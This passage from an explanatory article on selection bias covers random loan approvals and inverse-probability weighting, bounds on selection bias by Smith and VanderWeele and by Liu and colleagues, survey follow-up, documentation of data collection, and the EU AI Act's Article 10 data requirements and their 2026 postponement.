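with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. In general, the estimator divides each known outcome $y_i$ by the probability $\pi_i$ that the bank would observe it, then averages over all $N$ applicants:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is 1 for the 850 ordinary loans and 100/1,150 for the random ones. The bank can use the same weights, $1/\pi_i$, to train a model.

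The random loans also correct the order of the two income groups:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the bank's old records | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| Rejected applicants accepted at random | 36 | 64 |
| Defaults among them | 19 | 37 |
| Estimated default rate, all applicants | 30.0% | 44.9% |
| True default rate, all applicants | 30.0% | 45.0% |

These counts are close to what a random draw would produce on average. A real draw would vary, but it would put the groups in the right order about 99% of the time.

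The bank doesn't need to know why its officers rejected anyone. A random sample of applicants includes people with and without the unrecorded warning signs in the right proportions, which weighting the old loans by income can't do. But if officers can veto the applicants who worry them most, the sample is biased again. The sample also excludes people who never applied.

The chances of acceptance don't have to be equal, as long as the bank knows them and none is zero. It could accept 20% of the moderately risky applicants and 2% of the riskiest, then weight each accepted applicant by 5 or 50 respectively. This limits the losses but makes the estimate noisier, because a few people then have large weights.

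### A lender that approved loans at random

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans to customers in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% were bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the usual way.

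The data also include 18,047 rejected applications, but these can't be all the rejections from the same stream of applicants, because even if every one of them had been a bad risk, the overall bad rate would be only 58%. Many rejected applications are probably missing, since Monedo had historically accepted only 20–40% of applicants. At an acceptance rate of 30%, an overall bad rate of 66% would mean that about 78% of rejected applicants were bad risks.

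The researchers used the random loans to check other ways of measuring a model's performance. They trained models on ordinary loans, estimated each model's AUROC without the random loans, and compared the estimate with the model's actual AUROC on the random loans. Testing on held-back ordinary loans gave a typical error of 0.123. Reweighting those loans to resemble all applicants gave a similar error of 0.128, because the reweighted data still included only people the lender had accepted.

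A third method reduced the error to 0.011. It gives each rejected applicant a provisional probability of being a bad risk, for example from the lender's current model. It then draws outcomes from these probabilities many times, measures performance on accepted and rejected applicants together, and averages the results. The method depends on reasonable probabilities and the right mix of accepted and rejected applicants, though in simulations it beat testing on accepted applicants alone even when the probabilities were poor. Without the random loans, nobody could have measured its error for Monedo.

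Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using this method to set the acceptance rate could raise profits by about 8%. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants to improve the models themselves brought only modest gains. The random loans were expensive, however, because about 1,300 of the 1,967 went bad, roughly 530 more than if they had performed like ordinary loans.

### Costs and ethical limits

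Tax authorities face a similar problem because they usually audit returns that look suspicious. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits a random sample of returns under its National Research Program. The results help it estimate how much tax goes unpaid and improve its formulas for choosing returns to audit.

Random checks are inefficient when the problem is rare. If 1% of welfare recipients are overpaid, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of finding no overpayments ($0.99^{100} = 0.37$). Investigations also take up people's time and may frighten them, and most of the people checked will have done nothing wrong.

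The potential harm is greater in medicine. Catheterization is invasive, so doctors can't perform it on healthy-looking patients just to improve a dataset. A hospital could randomize testing only among patients whose doctors are unsure whether to test them, but the results would apply only to such borderline cases. Researchers could also measure a different outcome that is available for everyone, as Schubert and colleagues did with cardiac events.

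Loans can hurt borrowers too, since a default may leave them with debts and a damaged credit record. In court, a judge might release a few randomly chosen defendants who would normally be detained, but could not justly jail people at random to balance the data.

### Following up people who didn't respond

Surveys can use the same estimator with less risk of harm. Suppose a postal survey goes to 1,000 people and 400 reply, 40 of whom (10%) have depression. Interviewers then visit a random 60 of the 600 non-respondents. If all 60 answer and 18 of them (30%) have depression, the estimate for the whole group is $0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 22\%$.

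In practice, some people will refuse again. Suppose only 40 of the 60 answer, and 12 of those have depression. The 40 represent 400 of the original 1,000 people and add an estimated 120 cases to the 40 already known. The other 20 represent 200 people whose status is still unknown. The overall rate is therefore between 16%, if none of those 200 has depression, and 36%, if all of them do. Without the visits, the possible range would have been 4% to 64%.

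Sampling error makes the true range somewhat wider. People may also answer differently in person than by post, which could look like a difference between respondents and non-respondents. Interviewers can check for this by also interviewing a few people who replied by post.

### How strong would selection have to be?

The ends of such a range are called worst-case bounds. They require no assumption about the people who refused, but they are often too far apart to be useful. Analysts can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strong selection is.

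Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derive a limit of this kind for risk ratios. A risk ratio is the risk of an outcome among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among people who were not exposed. Suppose a hidden factor accounts for any remaining link between selection and the outcome. In the exposed group, let $u_1$ be the largest ratio by which this factor changes the risk of the outcome, and let $s_1$ measure how strongly the factor is associated with being in the study. Let $u_0$ and $s_0$ be the corresponding numbers for the unexposed group, with $s_0$ measuring the association with being left out. Then selection can inflate the risk ratio by at most

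$$\frac{u_1 s_1}{u_1 + s_1 - 1} \times \frac{u_0 s_0}{u_0 + s_0 - 1}$$

Their example is a Brazilian study of Zika virus in pregnancy and microcephaly, a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 13.0. For a rare condition, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. The study included live births and stillbirths but no pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Access to medical care could have influenced both microcephaly and whether a pregnancy ended early.

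Suppose $u_1$ and $u_0$ are both 2, $s_1$ is 1.7 and $s_0$ is 1.5. The formula gives 1.51, so selection of that strength could reduce the true ratio to no less than $73.1/1.51 = 48.4$. To explain away a ratio $R$ completely, if all four numbers are equal, each must be at least

$$\sqrt{R} + \sqrt{R - \sqrt{R}}$$

For the Zika study this is 16.6, and 6.7 at the lower end of the confidence interval. Few behavioral differences have effects that large, so selection is very unlikely to explain the whole result. A risk ratio of 1.2 would be much less secure, because four values of 1.42 would be enough to explain it.

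The data don't supply the four numbers, so an analyst has to justify them from other studies or knowledge of the subject. The formula also doesn't cover confounding or measurement error.

### An upper limit on a model's error

Smith and VanderWeele's formula applies to an association between two variables. Liu and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on a prediction model's average error in the target population, even when nobody has the model's inputs and outcomes for that population. Their method requires:

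- the biased dataset, including every variable that influenced selection
- individual records from the target population for at least one of those variables, such as age or income from a census
- the population mean and variance of every other variable that might have influenced selection.

The method makes two main assumptions. Once all the selection variables are known, selection must be unrelated to the model's inputs and the outcome. Every kind of person in the population must also have some chance of appearing in the dataset.

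Let $a$ stand for the selection variables with individual population records and $b$ for the remaining ones. Let $x$ be the model's inputs, $y$ the outcome and $\ell$ the model's loss, a measure of error that can't be negative. The bound is

$$R_{\text{population}} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{dataset}}\left[\frac{p(a)}{p(a \mid S=1)} \times \frac{\max_b\, p(x,y \mid a,b,S=1)}{p(x,y \mid a,S=1)} \times \ell(x,y)\right]$$

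The first fraction corrects the mix of the known variables $a$, and the second accounts for the unknown mix of $b$ in the population. Among people with the same $a$, the frequency of any combination of $x$ and $y$ is an average over the values of $b$. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the formula uses that number as an upper bound.

Suppose a model classifies every patient as healthy, so its error rate equals the rate of disease. It was tested at a hospital where selection depended on place of residence and insurance. Census records show where people live, but not how insurance varies by place of residence.

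| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital's patients | 80% | 20% |
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Disease rate, insured people | 4% | 6% |
| Disease rate, uninsured people | 8% | 14% |
| Uninsured, hospital's patients | 10% | 10% |
| Uninsured, population | 30% | 30% |

The model's error rate is 4.9% at the hospital. Correcting for residence alone raises the estimate to 5.6%, but the true rate in the population is 6.8%. Treating everyone as uninsured, the worse case in both places, gives an upper bound of $0.5 \times 8\% + 0.5 \times 14\% = 11\%$.

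That is higher than necessary. If the analyst knows that 30% of the population is uninsured, the error rate can be at most 7.4%, which would happen if all the uninsured people lived in rural areas. Liu and colleagues use population averages to identify which variables affected selection, but their formula doesn't use those averages to limit the worst case.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the remaining selection variables. The algorithm models the probability of selection as a function of a weighted sum of the candidates. It chooses the weights so that the dataset, after correction for selection, matches the population's means, variances or both. It repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the dataset and keeps the candidates whose weights are clearly different from zero.
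2. Estimate how common each combination of inputs and outcome is for each value of the selection variables. If all the variables are categories, this only requires counting.
3. Compare the dataset with the population records to calculate the correction for the known variables.
4. Multiply each record's loss by the two fractions in the formula, then average over the dataset.

### How well the upper limit worked

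The researchers tested the method on populations from which they had removed people, so they could compare the bound with the true error. They measured error with log loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69. They counted a bound as valid if it was above the true loss or very slightly below it.

One set of tests used synthetic data. Another used health records and survey answers from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research program. The third used the 2024 Cooperative Election Study to test a model that predicted who had voted. For that test, the researchers oversampled parents, strong partisans and people who follow the news, and undersampled people with more than two jobs.

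| Data | Valid bounds | Average distance above true loss | Valid estimates, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 90% | 0.06 | 50% |
| All of Us | 97% | 0.06 | 82% |
| Voter survey | 100% | 0.00 | 100% |

The first two rows are for selection rules that depended on combinations of variables. With simpler rules, 91% of the bounds for All of Us were valid, compared with 80% for the best alternative. The alternatives are weighting methods that try to estimate the loss itself, so their estimates should fall below it fairly often. The voter survey is weak evidence because it involved only one prediction task, and simple weighting also passed on that task.

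An average excess of 0.06 can matter. The first two sets of tests included only tasks on which selection had raised the log loss by at least 0.03. For a task at that minimum, a bound 0.06 too high would suggest an increase of 0.09, three times the real one.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on real selection. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, a widely used dataset from one Boston hospital, and treated All of Us as the population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the actual loss. But All of Us participants are volunteers, so this shows that the method can predict performance in a more diverse dataset, not necessarily in the whole country. For deaths in hospital, the researchers could calculate a bound but had no actual loss to compare it with.

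Small samples can make the bound too high to be useful or put it below the true error rate. In the insurance example, suppose the hospital had only three uninsured rural patients and two were ill. The bound would rise to 37%, because it would allow for a 67% disease rate among all rural people. If none of the few uninsured patients in either place happened to be ill, the bound would fall to 5%, below the true error rate of 6.8%.

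The bound can also fail when selection is very strong or depends on something the dataset doesn't record. For the emergency patients, the dataset would have to include the symptoms and test results that led doctors to order a catheterization. Continuous variables are also difficult. In tests on data that followed bell curves, the method estimated the frequencies badly, so the bound was too low about as much as the alternatives were.

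Liu and colleagues provide three rough checks. They compare estimated selection probabilities in the dataset and the population, look for very uneven weights, and test whether relationships between variables stay the same among people with different chances of selection. A failed check is a reason to distrust the bound, but passing all three can't prove the assumptions hold. Even a valid bound covers only the average error, so the model may do much worse for a particular group.

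### Records of who was left out

All of these calculations are easier if the people who collected the data recorded how they did it. Useful records include the rules for inclusion, the list from which people were chosen, the number who refused, and the number excluded at each later step. Here is what such a record might look like for the health survey, if 5,000 city residents and 5,000 rural residents lived in the region:

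| Step | City | Rural | Rural chance of passing, relative to city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the region | 5,000 | 5,000 | |
| On the contact list | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Replied | 1,000 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Kept after removal of incomplete forms | 800 | 200 | 1.0 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.25, the same figure you would get by comparing the finished dataset with a census, but only the record shows where the loss occurred. Better cleaning wouldn't help, because that step treated both groups equally. The survey team needs a better contact list and a way to get more replies from rural residents.

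An auditor can use such records for several other tests:

- A list of refusals or rejections makes it possible to draw a random follow-up sample.
- Saved copies of excluded records make it possible to audit a filter.
- The original order and dates of collection allow a test for changes over time.
- A complete record of the decision rule can show whether selection depended only on recorded features.

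Records of how cases were selected can determine which corrections are valid. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that a lender can treat outcomes as missing at random if it has documented every change to its scoring models and knows exactly how it approved loans. That assumption fails if staff overruled the model for reasons outside the data, such as a court judgment against an applicant. Logging those decisions and the reasons for them could make the assumption reasonable again.

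Records don't contain the answers of people who refused, and they may miss people who were never on the list the records started from. Privacy rules may limit what an organization can keep about people who declined, but counts by area or age group are often enough to calculate response rates.

Dataset documentation gives later users some of this information. In a datasheet, for example, a dataset's makers answer standard questions about its purpose, contents and collection, including whether it is a sample and how they drew it. Specific counts are the most useful part, because readers can use the numbers invited and recruited in each group to measure some of the bias that a statement such as "participants were volunteers" only suggests.

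### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these practices for high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and assessing eligibility for public benefits. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the setting in which it will operate.

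Article 10 also requires providers, the organizations that develop these systems or have them developed, to manage their data properly, including how they collect and clean it, what they assume it represents, and any gaps that would prevent compliance. Providers must examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act singles out cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs, such as when a model chooses whom to investigate.

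These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 10, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, says the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products.

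The amendments also changed the rules on sensitive data. To check whether a dataset underrepresents an ethnic group or people with a disability, a provider may need data on ethnicity or disability, which data protection law normally restricts. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, a provision van Bekkum (2025) analyzed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. A new Article 4a now contains this permission and extends it to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI. According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the extension doesn't oblige anyone to test for bias.

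The Act gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Harmonized standards could supply a threshold and specific tests, because a system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development, so no harmonized standard yet specifies how to test a dataset for selection bias.
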